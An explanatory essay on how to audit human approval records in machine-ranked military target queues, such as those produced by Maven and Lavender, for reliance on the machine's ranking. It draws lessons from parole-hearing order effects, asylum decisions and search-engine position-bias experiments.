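# Auditing human approval records for dependence on machine rank

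## Ranked target queues and the question an audit must answer

In military targeting, analysts collect intelligence on people, buildings and equipment, then propose candidates for attack to someone with the authority to approve or reject a strike. Since about 2020, some armed forces have given part of this work to software that searches the intelligence, proposes candidates and ranks them by priority. Such software is usually called an AI-enabled decision-support system. A person still approves or rejects each candidate, but now works through a list sorted by a machine.

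Ranking makes the approvals hard to interpret. If reviewers approve most of the targets at the top of the queue and fewer at the bottom, the machine may have put the strongest cases first, or the reviewers may be following its ranking. An audit tries to distinguish these explanations using approval records, which log what a reviewer saw, in what order, what the reviewer decided and when. Parole boards, cancer screening programs and web search companies have faced the same problem, usually with better data than armies publish.

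A *nomination* is one item, such as a proposed target, that a human reviewer approves or rejects. The machine may give it a *score*, which is a number, and a *rank*, which is its place in the machine's order, with 1 at the top. It may also assign a *tier*, a labelled band of scores or ranks such as "high priority". *Display order* is the order in which the reviewer sees the nominations, which may differ from their rank. *Merit* is how well the evidence supports approval under the rules in force. Most of the difficulty in an audit arises because nobody observes merit directly.

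### How a nomination reaches a reviewer

Fixed and fleeting targets enter the US system through different processes. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, a report on the bombing of a school in the Iranian city of Minab, cites former military leaders on the process for fixed sites. These sites go on a list that the United States has compiled over decades and that Central Command, the US headquarters for the Middle East, maintains. Military lawyers scrutinize the list, and human reviewers review the targets again in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike. According to Semafor, AI mostly helps with targets that are unknown or moving.

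For those, the path can be much shorter. The best-known US system is Maven Smart System, built by the software company Palantir. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes the system based on the Pentagon's public demonstrations. A user selects a target the AI has detected and looks at which nearby forces could strike it. The user then compares the options by time to strike, distance and fuel, orders the strike, and watches the result through surveillance feeds.

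The software first selects what the user sees. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) lists six functions of a decision-support system, starting with taking in sensor reports, imagery and intelligence and producing information tailored to each user's job. One of its examples is an officer who directs artillery and missile fire for an army corps. The software gives that officer the likely threats, a priority for engaging them, and the units best placed to do it. Scores, ranks and tiers are ways of expressing that priority.

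Another function on the same list lets users build their own dashboards and rearrange their own workflows. Two officers could therefore see the same nominations in different orders, for example one sorted by priority and the other by region. An auditor who has only the machine's rank wouldn't know what either officer saw first.

The reviewer must approve or reject each nomination under the laws of war, which require an attacker to distinguish military targets from civilians, take feasible precautions, and weigh the expected civilian harm against the military advantage. A machine's ranking may instead reflect how valuable or urgent a target is, or how likely a person is to belong to an armed group. An enemy headquarters can rank first on value and still fail review because it is next to a hospital. Rank therefore doesn't measure whether a nomination should be approved, although in a decent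 system highly ranked nominations will often merit approval.

### What is public about the systems in use

Lavender, which the Israeli military has used in Gaza, is the scoring system that public sources describe in the most detail. According to Human Rights Watch (2024), Lavender uses machine learning to score residents of Gaza on the suspected likelihood that they belong to an armed group, and officers reportedly set the score above which a person can become a target. The Israeli military has acknowledged a tool of this kind only in general terms, as a "database whose purpose is to cross-reference intelligence sources".

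The best-known figures about Lavender come from Yuval Abraham's investigation for the Israeli publications +972 Magazine and Local Call. Fortune (2024) repeated the main figures, which were scores from 1 to 100, as many as 37,000 people on the list, and an accuracy of about 90 percent. The sources were unnamed, and Fortune had not verified their claims. According to the passage that Longreads (2024) reproduced, the army gave officers sweeping approval early in the war to adopt Lavender's lists, without requiring them to check why the machine had chosen someone or to look at the raw intelligence. One source described spending about 20 seconds on a target before authorizing a bombing, only to make sure that the target was male.

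If that account is right, it shows that officers depended heavily on the list, but not that they depended on rank within it. Human Rights Watch describes a score and a cutoff, which divides people into two groups without ranking the people within each group. An officer who approves everyone above the cutoff may treat scores of 99 and 81 alike.

Ranking is more explicit in the US case. The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, in a campaign the US military named Operation Epic Fury. Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, write that Central Command used Anthropic's AI model Claude through Maven to generate and prioritize roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Georgia Tech (2026), citing the Washington Post, also reports that Claude was used with Maven to prioritize targets in both Iran and Venezuela. The Arms Control Association's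 *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* reports a White House count of 8 April that put the total at more than 13,000 targets in 38 days. Brian Hudson writes in *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026) that Maven supported almost all of the US strikes, and that in March the Pentagon made it a "program of record", a status meant to secure its funding.

Those numbers are a reason to ask how long each target was reviewed, but answering that also requires the number of reviewers and the history of each nomination. With a thousand targets in a day, a single desk working around the clock would have 86 seconds for each, and twenty desks would have nearly half an hour. Some of the first day's targets had presumably been on the long-standing list for years, and the average over the whole 38 days was about 340 a day.

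Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco report that in 2022 a team of 20 in the US Army's XVIII Airborne Corps used Maven to do targeting work that had taken 2,000 people in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Maven had 20,000 active users by 2025, and every US combatant command had licenses by early 2026. The staffing figures do not show which steps the team of 20 still did by hand.

The plainest official description of AI ranking came during the Iran campaign, in MIT Technology Review's 12 March 2026 article *A defense official reveals how AI chatbots could be used for targeting decisions*. According to the news digest *US military explores AI chatbots for targeting prioritization*, the official said that generative AI could help rank targets and recommend which to strike first, and that humans would vet the output before any action. The official described this as a possibility, but the press reports about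 Claude and Maven describe it as already under way. In both accounts, a person receives a list of targets ranked by a machine.

### Final decisions and rubber stamps

The US military responds to these worries by saying that people stay in charge. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, wrote in a post on 11 March 2026, "Humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot" (quoted in Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco). Cooper added that AI tools do in seconds work that used to take hours or days.

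Critics mostly accept that a human gives the approval but doubt that it means much. One of Abraham's sources used the phrase "rubber stamp". Dorsey and Bo (2025), in *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle*, argue from reported Israeli practice that software now helps identify, select and nominate targets, and that this can displace human judgment in decisions with legal weight. Shoker and Dorsey, in *Testing the Limits*, say that such systems preserve human control in name only, and they call for independent oversight that can audit how people and machines work together. Steven Feldstein, a former US deputy assistant secretary of state, told O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, that operators' time to review the intelligence is "exceedingly small". Witnesses told Congress in September that human approval may not be enough to ensure control,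 Oliverio (2026) reported in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*.

Cooper and the critics could both be right. A person can make every final decision, in the sense that no strike happens without human approval, and still approve whatever comes first. The two pictures differ in whether the person's decisions would have changed if the machine had ordered the list another way, which the term "final decision" doesn't specify.

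An approval rate doesn't show whether reviewers relied on the machine's ranking. Reviewers might approve 97 percent of nominations because they rubber-stamp them, or because they reviewed carefully and earlier stages had already removed the weak cases. A low rate isn't conclusive either. Without opening a file, reviewers could approve the top half of every list and reject the rest. Their 50 percent approval rate would look strict, even though they decided every case by rank.

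Review times are better evidence, but still incomplete. Twenty seconds is too short to read an intelligence file, so a log full of 20-second approvals would count heavily against a claim of independent review at that step, though someone else might have read the file. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) compares the Israeli military's account of Lavender with the newspapers', and the comparison depends on whether there is a second line of analysis and vetting between the machine's initial screening and the team that handles the strike. Long reviews don't prove independence either, because a reviewer can spend ten minutes writing up a decision they made in the first five seconds based on the label "high priority".

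Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the State and Defense Departments on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk lies in whether anyone checks the answer afterwards. Such checks would show how often approved strikes were mistakes. They would not by themselves show whether reviewers had assessed the machine's judgments independently or just repeated them, because an accurate machine can produce few mistakes for a while even if reviewers don't scrutinize its output.

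Public evidence suggests that the US military has not been looking into this. Defense One (2026) found little evidence that the Pentagon monitors how AI tools affect the people who use them. Hudson notes that no rule requires an independent audit after grave civilian harm. Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026) reports that a US military spokesperson said the military has "no way of knowing" whether it used AI in specific airstrikes. Without that knowledge, the military could not determine what rank the AI had given a target.

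### A definition of rank dependence

"Following the machine" is too loose a phrase to measure. A better one starts from a single nomination and imagines it at two places in the queue. Write Y(a) = 1 if the reviewer would approve the nomination at rank a, and Y(a) = 0 if the reviewer would reject it there. Write Y(b) for the same thing at rank b. The evidence file is identical in both cases, and so are the reviewer and the rules. Statisticians call Y(a) and Y(b) *potential outcomes*, since each is what would happen under one arrangement. *Rank dependence* is their average difference over the nominations in question:

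E[Y(a) − Y(b)]

Here E stands for the average. If a reviewer would decide 88 of 100 nominations the same way at rank 3 and rank 150, but would approve the other 12 at rank 3 and reject them at rank 150, rank dependence is 0.12, or 12 percentage points. The 88 contribute nothing, whether the reviewer approves or rejects them. A reviewer who approves everything at every rank therefore has a rank dependence of zero, so the measure detects deference to the order but not blanket approval of anything on the list. The same definition applies to tiers and displayed scores, with "labelled high priority" and "labelled routine" in place of a and b.

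The catch is that each nomination normally goes through the queue once, at one rank. The record holds Y(a) or Y(b) and never both. What an analyst can compute is the approval rate among nominations that happened to stand at rank a, minus the rate among different nominations that stood at rank b. With R for the rank that the machine actually gave, that gap splits into two parts:

E[Y | R = a] − E[Y | R = b] = E[Y(a) − Y(b) | R = a] + { E[Y(b) | R = a] − E[Y(b) | R = b] }

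The first term on the right is rank dependence for the nominations that the machine placed at rank a. The term in curly brackets compares the two groups as if the reviewer had seen both at rank b, so any difference comes from the nominations themselves, and in the simplest case from their merit. If the machine sorts at all well, the higher-ranked nominations have better evidence, and the bracketed term is positive even for a reviewer who ignores rank.

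Merit is then a *confounder*: it affects both rank and approval, so the two can move together even if neither causes the other. Merit can also hide an effect of rank. Suppose the machine puts urgent targets first, and urgent targets tend to be legally harder. If both groups were shown at the same position, the top group would be approved 80 percent of the time and the bottom group 90 percent. If being at the top adds 10 percentage points, both groups end up at 90 percent, and the record shows no gap despite the 10-point dependence on rank.

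An analyst can try to hold merit fixed by comparing nominations with similar files, such as those with the same number of independent sources. This helps to the extent that the file contains everything that influenced both the machine and the reviewer. That is a strong assumption in intelligence work, since reviewers may know things from a briefing or a phone call that nobody logged.

### Three routes from rank to approval

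A high rank and an approval can go together for reasons that call for different remedies.

A target's position in the queue can affect approval through the reviewer's attention, even if the reviewer has no trust in the machine. The reviewer reaches the top of the list first, perhaps while fresh and unhurried, and the bottom late in a shift. An alphabetical list could have the same effect. The direction of the effect isn't obvious, because a tired reviewer might reject whatever looks complicated or might approve it to be done with it. The machine's rank matters here only so far as it determines the display order.

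A reviewer who trusts a label or score treats "high priority" or a 94 as a reason to approve. Human Rights Watch uses the term "automation bias" for excessive trust in the outputs of digital tools, and cites findings that people keep relying on these outputs even when other information contradicts them. Kane and Chaudhry see a particular danger in generative models, which give fluent recommendations with precise coordinates and prioritized targets. This kind of trust can influence approval wherever the label is visible, including at the bottom of the screen.

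In the merit case, the nomination has better evidence, which is why the machine ranked it high and why the reviewer approved it. The approval does not depend on the rank, so the reviewer would still approve the same file if it were at the bottom of the queue with no score attached.

Rank dependence, as defined above, includes attention and trust but not merit. Dependence through trust may not always be a fault, since a score can summarize information that the reviewer has no time to read, and a reviewer who relies on an accurate score may make fewer mistakes than one who ignores it. But the military's assurance rests on the human as a separate check, and a reviewer who relies on the score adds little independent checking. The reported figures for Lavender are 90 percent accuracy and a list of 37,000 people. If that accuracy held across the list, about 3,700 people would be on it wrongly.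 A reviewer who follows the list would approve all of them. One who reads the evidence and catches half of the errors would stop about 1,850, but would spend more hours and reject some correct nominations by mistake.

### Two reviewers with the same record

In a hypothetical queue, a machine has ranked 200 nominations from 1 to 200. It has sorted them fairly well, so 90 of the 100 nominations in the top half deserve approval, as do 60 of the 100 in the bottom half. Reviewer A reads every file, decides on the evidence, and approves exactly those 150. Reviewer B doesn't read the files and approves 90 percent of the top half and 60 percent of the bottom half, choosing the rejections at random.

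Both reviewers approve 150 of 200 nominations, and their approval rates are identical at every rank, with a 30-point gap between top and bottom. In the equation, A's gap comes entirely from the expression in curly brackets, while B's comes entirely from the first term.

Now someone shuffles the display order and shows no scores. Each half of the screen then holds about 50 nominations from the machine's top half and about 50 from its bottom half.

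| Approval rates | Reviewer A (evidence) | Reviewer B (position) |
|---|---|---|
| Machine's order: top half / bottom half | 90% / 60% | 90% / 60% |
| After the shuffle, by place on the screen | 75% / 75% | 90% / 60% |
| After the shuffle, by the machine's rank | 90% / 60% | 75% / 75% |

A's approvals travel with the files, and B's stay with the places on the screen.

Real reviewers will be somewhere in between, which makes the original record even less informative. If a reviewer goes by position for a share *s* of nominations, chosen without regard to merit, and by evidence for the rest, the gap in the machine's order is 30 points for every value of *s* from 0 to 1. After the shuffle, the gap is 30 × *s* points by screen position and 30 × (1 − *s*) points by machine rank. A reviewer who goes by position 40 percent of the time would show gaps of 12 and 18 points, respectively.

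Before the shuffle, *s* is not *identified* in the statistical sense, meaning that no number of nominations in the machine's order could pin it down to one value. A larger sample of this kind would not even narrow the range for *s*, because the data lack variation in order.

An audit that tests only the display order could clear a reviewer who relies entirely on the machine's scores. Suppose the scores stay on screen, and Reviewer C ignores both the evidence and the position but approves 90 percent of the nominations with scores in the top half and 60 percent of the others. Each nomination keeps its score when the list is shuffled, so C's approvals would still follow the machine's rank, and C's line in the table would be identical to A's. Detecting C's reliance on the score requires changing or hiding it while keeping the file the same.

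Web search companies have shuffled results on purpose, but a commander has obvious reasons not to shuffle live targets. An auditor must instead look for occasions when the order changed for reasons unrelated to merit, and confirm that they were unrelated.

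## Israeli parole hearings: an order effect disputed because the order was not random

In Israeli parole hearings, the order in which a board heard prisoners seemed unrelated to their prospects. If so, their chances of parole should have been about the same first thing in the morning and just before lunch. *Extraneous factors in judicial decisions* (Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso, 2011) reported that the chances were very different. The finding became famous as the "hungry judge" effect, and much of the debate since then has been about how the hearings were ordered.

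The data were 1,112 rulings by eight judges over 50 days, on two boards that handled about 40 percent of Israel's parole requests. A judge heard between 14 and 35 cases a day, spent about six minutes on each, and took two food breaks, which split the day into three sessions. At the start of a session, judges ruled for the prisoner about 65 percent of the time. The rate fell to nearly zero by the end of the session and returned to about 65 percent after the break. The advantage of being heard early in a session remained after the analysis controlled for the severity of the crime, previous imprisonments, time served and whether the prisoner had a rehabilitation program to go to.

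They suggested that repeated decisions tire judges, and that a tired judge falls back on the status quo, which for a prisoner means staying in prison. Favorable rulings did seem to take more effort. They took 7.4 minutes on average, against 5.2 for unfavorable ones, and the written verdicts were nearly twice as long. But the authors did not measure fatigue directly, and they couldn't separate the effect of food from that of rest.

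They also counted a decision to delay as a rejection, and delays made up almost half of the rejections. Some of the fall could therefore come from judges putting cases off instead of turning prisoners down. Anyone auditing approvals from a system with a "hold" button also has to choose whether to count holds as rejections.

### Three accounts of the order

According to Danziger and colleagues, a case's position in the order depended, with rare exceptions, on when the prisoner's attorney arrived. The attorneys waited in a room where they couldn't see how many cases had gone before or whether the judge had eaten. The judge chose when to take a break but knew nothing about the next case. If this is right, nobody could have put the stronger cases first on purpose.

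Weinshall-Margel and Shapard (2011), in *Overlooked factors in the analysis of parole decisions*, talked to people involved in the hearings, including a panel judge, and learned that the case order was not random. Boards might try to finish all the cases from one prison before a break, and within a session the prisoners without lawyers, who were less likely to get parole, usually went last. Approvals would then fall over a session even if the judge did not tire, because more of the later prisoners had no lawyer.

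The original authors replied that the downward trend persisted when they controlled for legal representation. Glöckner (2016), in *The irrational hungry judge effect revisited*, notes that they did not report whether the trend was as steep as before, and thinks it probably was not.

Meier, Levav and colleagues (2025) gave a third account in *Early Release via Parole and Recidivism*, for which two of the original authors returned to the same setting with new data. Officials told them that the prison service had set the order at random, though traffic could change it by delaying the prison vans and the lawyers.

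These accounts are hard to reconcile. Only about 40 percent of the prisoners in the newer data had a lawyer, so lawyers' arrival times can't have determined the positions of the rest. Prisoners in the first three places of a session were 17 percentage points more likely to have a lawyer than those who came later (standard error 4 points), so a random draw is a poor explanation too. Nobody seems to have recorded at the time why each case was placed where it was, and researchers have been trying to reconstruct the reasons from interviews ever since.

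### A judge who ignores position

Glöckner's own objection applies even if the cases arrive in random order. It concerns when judges stop for a break, and it relies on the fact that favorable rulings take longer.

Glöckner simulated a judge who makes no errors. Of 10,000 cases in random order, 36 percent deserve a favorable ruling and get one. The judge works in 60-minute sessions and postpones any case that would run over the limit, making it the first case of the next session. With five minutes left, 46 percent of the unfavorable cases would still fit, but only 12 percent of the favorable ones. A case heard in those last five minutes therefore has about a 13 percent chance of a favorable ruling, compared with 36 percent for all cases. The postponed cases are longer and more often favorable, so they raise the rate at the start of the next session.

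The simulation produced a steep fall in favorable rulings within each session and a recovery after the break, much like the real data. By design, the rulings did not depend on rank, since each case would have received the same ruling at any position. A target reviewer who saves complicated files for after the shift change could produce a similar pattern in an approval record.

The judge in this simulation needs some idea of how long the next case will take, perhaps from the thickness of the file or the presence of a lawyer. Danziger and colleagues maintain that the real judges had no advance details. When Glöckner removed the foresight from the simulation, the fall in favorable rulings disappeared. It returned, at about 15 percentage points, when Glöckner added a slight correlation between successive rulings and dropped the last 5 percent of cases in each session, as Danziger and colleagues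 had done to avoid tiny samples at late positions. Trimming the end of a session removes cases that run past the time limit, which tend to be long and therefore favorable.

Glöckner estimates that time management could account for a fall of 15 to 45 percentage points, and concedes that this leaves some of the pattern unexplained. The simulated sessions began at about 45 percent favorable, while the real ones began at about 65 percent. Time management explains the high rate at the start of the day especially poorly, because judges probably carried few cases over from one day to the next. But a replication study of mental depletion in 23 laboratories had found almost no effect, so depletion also looked far too weak to explain a fall from 65 percent to nearly zero.

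### New hearings and a smaller effect

The data published in 2025 allow a better test of both objections. Meier and colleagues started from 2,360 cases in 2005, 2006 and 2008 and kept 804 rulings on new parole requests, leaving out postponed cases and those the lawyer and the prosecution had settled beforehand. The approval rate again fell with position, but less steeply, from about 60 percent to about 30. With controls, each later place lowered the chance of parole by 1.4 percentage points. Meier and colleagues suggest that trimming, which they did not repeat, may explain the steeper fall in the original study.

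Differences in legal representation explain little of the decline in parole rates. Prisoners with a lawyer were 18 percentage points more likely to get parole, other recorded factors being equal. If lawyers were 17 points more common in the first three places in the hearing order, that should raise the parole rate there by only about 3 points (0.17 × 0.18) relative to the rest. The decline also appeared both among prisoners with lawyers and among those without.

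The time-management account predicts longer cases at the start of a session, but Meier and colleagues found no such trend. The decline shrank but did not disappear when they dropped the first three or the last three cases of each session. When they counted delays as refusals, the estimate stayed within its original margin of error.

The new data would be more reassuring if a wholly separate team had collected them. Confidentiality rules kept Glöckner from getting the original records. Meier and colleagues do cite Daljord, Urminsky and Ureta (2017), who reproduced the main patterns in the original data but found that the details did not entirely fit a formal model of judges falling back on the status quo.

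Two sets of records therefore show a decline with position, and neither lawyers nor session planning seems to account for all of it. The fall to nearly zero is probably exaggerated, and there is little evidence that hunger explains the decline, since nobody measured hunger. It is harder to tell whether position caused the remaining decline, because that depends on what the records left out.

### Asylum judges and the case before

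US asylum courts hear cases in an order that is closer to random. The courts assign cases to judges at random, and each judge generally takes them first come, first served, so a strong case should be about as likely to follow a grant of asylum as a denial. *Decision Making Under the Gambler's Fallacy* (Chen, Moskowitz and Shue, 2016) uses these courts to study the narrower question of whether a judge's decision on one case affects the next.

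The test compares a judge's decisions right after a grant with the same judge's decisions right after a denial, allowing for how generous the judge and the court have been lately. Judges were up to 3.3 percentage points more likely to deny a case if they had granted the one before. The authors estimate that about 2 percent of decisions would have gone the other way in a different sequence. They attribute this to the gambler's fallacy, the belief that a run of similar outcomes is due to end. A judge who has just seen a deserving applicant expects the next one to be less deserving.

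Asylum cases are heard first come, first served, which isn't random, and similar applicants may well arrive together. But that would make neighboring decisions more alike, and the asylum study found them less alike, so the order would tend to hide the effect. In the parole study, the suspected problem is that prisoners with lawyers were heard earlier, which would by itself make approval rates fall as the hearings went on. This is a large part of why a 3-point effect in asylum courts is easier to believe than a 65-point effect in parole hearings.

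Successive parole rulings depend on each other in the opposite direction. Danziger and colleagues found that the more favorable rulings a judge had made so far that day, the more likely the next one was to be favorable. Judges may have generous days, or similar prisoners may have come before the board in batches, and it isn't possible to tell which from the records.

A machine-ranked queue places strong nominations next to other strong ones by design, so neighboring decisions will agree even if the reviewer judges each file independently. That agreement could easily hide a contrast effect of 3 points. The ordering also complicates the definition of rank dependence, because moving a nomination from rank 150 to rank 3 changes its position and what the reviewer has just seen, and both could affect the decision.

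An auditor also cannot assume that later cases do worse. Meier and colleagues mention a different asylum study, by Plonsky and colleagues (2019), in which judges decided up to five cases a day and the applicants who came earlier were less likely to get asylum.

### Merit that nobody recorded

When the order of cases may not be random, analysts usually control for the features of each case, but this adjusts only for the differences in merit that those features capture.

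Israeli law specifies what a parole judge should consider, and the newer data contain proxies for most of it. They lack pending indictments, the experts' opinions of the prisoner's behavior and anything that came up only at the hearing. The recorded features may also be weaker measures of merit than they appear. In the 2011 data, the severity of the crime and the time served had no consistent effect on the rulings, and 98 percent of prisoners had a rehabilitation program. Prisoners heard early and late who look alike on such features could still differ in whatever influenced the judges. Glöckner adds that controlling for a relevant feature, such as severity, does not remove all of its influence if it is recorded only in rough categories or with errors.

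Meier and colleagues measured how much the estimated effect of position changed when they added the recorded features to the analysis, and used this to judge how much the unrecorded ones might change it. They calculated that the unrecorded features would have to be more than three times as strongly tied to position as the recorded ones before the true effect could be zero. This is fairly reassuring for hearings whose order nobody had deliberately based on merit, but it assumes that the recorded features are a decent guide to the missing ones.

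A later outcome can sometimes stand in for a case's merit. *Quantifying the cost of decision fatigue* (2021) examined credit decisions at a bank where an electronic system, not the credit officers, set the order of the cases. The study also tested whether the time of day predicted loan repayment, which would have suggested that riskier applications came at particular hours. It concluded that case ordering did not explain its results. Targets rarely allow this check, because a rejected nomination has no later record comparable to a repayment history.

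Software that ranks a target queue is meant to order nominations by merit. Suppose 200 nominations look identical in the log, each with two independent sources. Half have a clear image of the target and half a blurred one, but the log doesn't record image quality. The machine uses the images to rank the nominations and puts 80 of the 100 with clear images in the top half of the queue. The reviewer ignores rank and approves 90 percent of nominations with clear images and 50 percent of those with blurred ones.

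The approval rate is then 82 percent in the top half and 58 percent in the bottom half. An auditor who controls for the number of sources would still find a 24-point gap, and would be wrong to attribute any of it to rank.

Suppose the organization starts logging image quality, and one in five entries is wrong, regardless of rank. Among nominations with the same entry, the gap between the halves is still about 18 points. Logging image quality has removed only a quarter of the problem, even though it is the right thing to record.

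A log that held everything that goes into the machine's score would create a different problem, because any two nominations that matched on all of it would have the same score. Their ranks could differ only for reasons such as a busier queue on one of the days, the way the software breaks ties, or a software update between the two. An auditor could use only those differences in rank to test for rank dependence.

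## Web search: swapping results to measure the pull of position

A search engine can create differences in rank unrelated to merit by moving a result up or down the page. Search researchers tried this because they wanted to use clicks as a cheap measure of *relevance*, meaning how well a result answers what the user was looking for. But search engines put the results they rate highest at the top, and people click mostly at the top, so click logs mix relevance with position, just as an approval record mixes merit with rank.

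### Students, Google and an eye-tracker

In *Accurately Interpreting Clickthrough Data as Implicit Feedback* (2005), Joachims, Granka and colleagues asked Cornell University students to answer ten questions using Google, such as where the tallest mountain in New York is, while an eye-tracker recorded what they looked at. In the first phase, 34 students saw results in Google's own order, and 29 of them had usable eye recordings. Students looked at the first two results almost equally often but clicked the first much more often.

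The students may have clicked the first result because it was usually better, or because Google had put it first. To find out which, the team recruited 22 more students and randomly assigned each to one of three versions of the results page. The *normal* version kept Google's order, the *swapped* version exchanged the top two results, and the *reversed* version listed all ten or so results from last to first. Software between the students and Google made the changes, and none of the students suspected anything. The eye-tracker gave usable data for 16 students, split 6, 5 and 5 across the three versions.

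The experiment also had a separate measure of merit, which an audit of approval records usually lacks. Judges other than the students ranked the results by how promising their titles and excerpts looked. When two judges both had a preference between two results, they agreed 82.5 percent of the time. The table below shows how often students chose the result the judges preferred, on pages where the judges thought one of the top two was better and the student clicked exactly one of them.

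| Version of the page | Better result in first place | Better result in second place |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 19 of 20 | 2 of 7 |
| Swapped | 15 of 16 | 7 of 17 |

Students nearly always chose the better result when it came first, and mostly chose the worse one when it didn't. *Evaluating the Accuracy of Implicit Feedback from Clicks and Query Reformulations* (Joachims, Granka and colleagues, 2007) gives a probability of 0.003, for each version of the page, that a difference this large would arise by chance. That calculation treats every page as an independent observation, but the pages came from a handful of students who each made many searches, so the evidence is weaker than the figure suggests.

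Across all pages, including those without a click, users clicked the result Google ranked first on 42 percent of pages when it was shown first and 12 percent when it was shown second. They clicked the result Google ranked second on 8 percent of pages when it was shown second and 34 percent when it was shown first.

The students still judged the results for themselves. In the reversed version they looked further down the page, and the average rank of a clicked result went from 2.66 to 4.03. Someone who ignored merit would have kept clicking in the same places. The students also clicked less often (0.64 clicks per search, down from 0.80), and the judges rated the clicked results somewhat worse.

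It is less clear why position mattered. The 2005 article concludes that users trust the search engine's ranking. The 2007 version concludes only that position influences clicks, and offers trust as a conjecture. That caution seems right, because students who clicked the first result had looked at the second one beforehand only 57 percent of the time. In the other cases, they may just have clicked the first result that looked good.

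A recent experiment has far more data. Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024), in *An engine not a camera*, gave 85 volunteers a browser extension that randomly rearranged their everyday Google and Bing results. The extension took about 40 milliseconds, finished before the page became visible, and kept the same arrangement if someone reloaded the page or repeated the search. The team discarded each volunteer's first four days of data, in case people behaved differently while the study was fresh in their minds.

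That left 45,625 clicks, nearly all on Google. Google's top result received 43 percent of clicks in its usual place and 24 percent when the extension moved it down one. In a target audit, this would be a rank dependence of 19 percentage points for a single step. Moving the result down two places reduced its share by 27 points.

### What a swap cancels

The simplest way to turn such results into a general measure is the *position-based model*. It supposes that a user clicks a result only after examining it, and that the chance of examining it depends only on where it is:

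P(click) = p(k) × r

Here p(k), called the *position propensity*, is the chance that the user examines position k. The item's relevance, r, is the chance that the user clicks the item once they have examined it.

Suppose users examine the first position 80 percent of the time and the second 40 percent of the time. Result A has a relevance of 0.5 and result B has 0.3. The engine puts A first, so A gets clicks on 40 percent of pages and B on 12 percent. The ratio is 3.3, but it reflects both A's higher position and its greater relevance. Swapping the results provides the two missing measurements, A's click rate in second position and B's in first.

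| | In first place | In second place | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Result A (relevance 0.5) | 40% | 20% | 2 |
| Result B (relevance 0.3) | 24% | 12% | 2 |

Reading along a row, the relevance is the same in both places and cancels:

p(1)r / p(2)r = p(1) / p(2)

The position ratio is therefore 2, and calculating it doesn't require knowing how relevant A or B is. The remaining factor of 1.67 in the original comparison comes from A's higher relevance (0.5 / 0.3).

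A swap can measure the ratio between two positions' propensities, but not their actual values. If users examined the positions 40 and 20 percent of the time and the results had relevances of 1.0 and 0.6, the four click rates would be the same as with examination rates of 80 and 40 percent and relevances of 0.5 and 0.3. Researchers therefore usually set the first position's propensity to 1 and express the others relative to it.

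No one needs to see the same item twice, either. If a coin toss decides which pages get the swap, the two groups of pages will have about the same average relevance, which cancels in the same way when the groups are compared. This matters for targets because a nomination normally goes through the queue only once.

With the Cornell figures, the ratio is about 3.4 for Google's top result (42 / 12) and 4.2 for its second (34 / 8). The newer Google data give 1.8 (43 / 24). The measures differ slightly, since the Cornell figures are shares of pages and the newer ones are shares of clicks, but a gap this wide suggests that the pull of position varies a lot with the users and the screen. Using either number for a target queue would be a mistake.

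### When the item above matters

The position-based model assumes that a result's chance of a click doesn't depend on its neighbors. Craswell, Zoeter and colleagues (2008), in *An experimental comparison of click position-bias models*, tested this at Microsoft by swapping neighboring results in the live traffic of a major search engine. They compared four explanations of the clicks that followed:

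- users look at everything and judge each result on its merits, so position has no effect
- some users click the first result indiscriminately
- attention decays down the page, as in the position-based model
- users read from the top and leave as soon as they find something worthwhile, which is called the *cascade model*

The cascade model best explained clicks near the top of the page, and neither indiscriminate clicking nor a simple decay of attention fitted well. Further down, according to the blog post *Papers from WSDM 2008 on click position bias and social bookmark data* (2007), the model with no position effect was the most accurate. The team thought that people might read in two ways, taking the first good result near the top and, if they find none, scanning all the rest.

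Under the cascade model, a swap no longer gives the same ratio for both results. Results A and B again have relevances of 0.5 and 0.3. With A on top, A gets clicks on 50 percent of pages, and B gets 30 percent of the other half, which is 15 percent. With B on top, B gets 30 percent and A gets half of the remaining 70, which is 35 percent. The ratio of clicks in first place to clicks in second is about 1.4 for A and 2 for B. A gains less from the top place because B, when ranked first, takes only 30 percent of the clicks before users reach A, while A takes 50 percent before they reach B. An analyst who finds that the ratio changes systematically from item to item has a reason to distrust the position-based model.

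The cascade model doesn't fully explain the Cornell results, however. Under that model, Google's top result should have drawn clicks on about 28 percent of pages when it was moved to second place, since 66 percent of users would have passed over the result above it and 42 percent of those would have clicked. The actual figure was 12 percent. The sample was small, but something else, perhaps trust, seems to have affected clicks as well.

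Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Pre-2005 Use To Test Swapping Position 2 & 4 For Years* (2016) reports a conference talk by Google's Paul Haahr about an experiment that ran from about 2001 to 2005. Google swapped the second and fourth results for a tiny share of searchers, and the first result got many more clicks even though it hadn't moved. Neither model predicts this, because in both models the results below the first can't affect its clicks. A talk reported in the trade press is weak evidence, but the effect is plausible, since a weaker second result makes the first look better.

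People still use such models. The software library *CLAX* (2025) fits several kinds to data with billions of query-document pairs. In an audit, a swap measures the effect of a new arrangement, and only approximately the effect of one item's rank.

### How much to move

Experimenters can shuffle the entire list, swap the top item with one further down, or randomly swap neighboring items. Here is what each method would do to a queue of 200 nominations.

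| Design | What moves | What the data can estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Full shuffle | Nearly every item, by 67 places on average | The effect of every position relative to every other |
| Swap of rank 1 and rank k | Two items, by k − 1 places each | The effect of rank 1 relative to rank k |
| Random swaps of neighbors | About half of the items, by one place each | The effect of each rank relative to the next |

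A full shuffle makes the analysis easy because every position receives items of the same average merit. The click rates by position then equal the propensities, up to a common factor. But the user loses the ranking, so the best item is as likely to be at the bottom as at the top.

Mendler-Dünner and colleagues report that the European Commission had to abandon an experiment with Bing results after a week because users reacted to the drop in quality. The researchers kept their own swaps to the top three results, and their test users didn't seem to notice.

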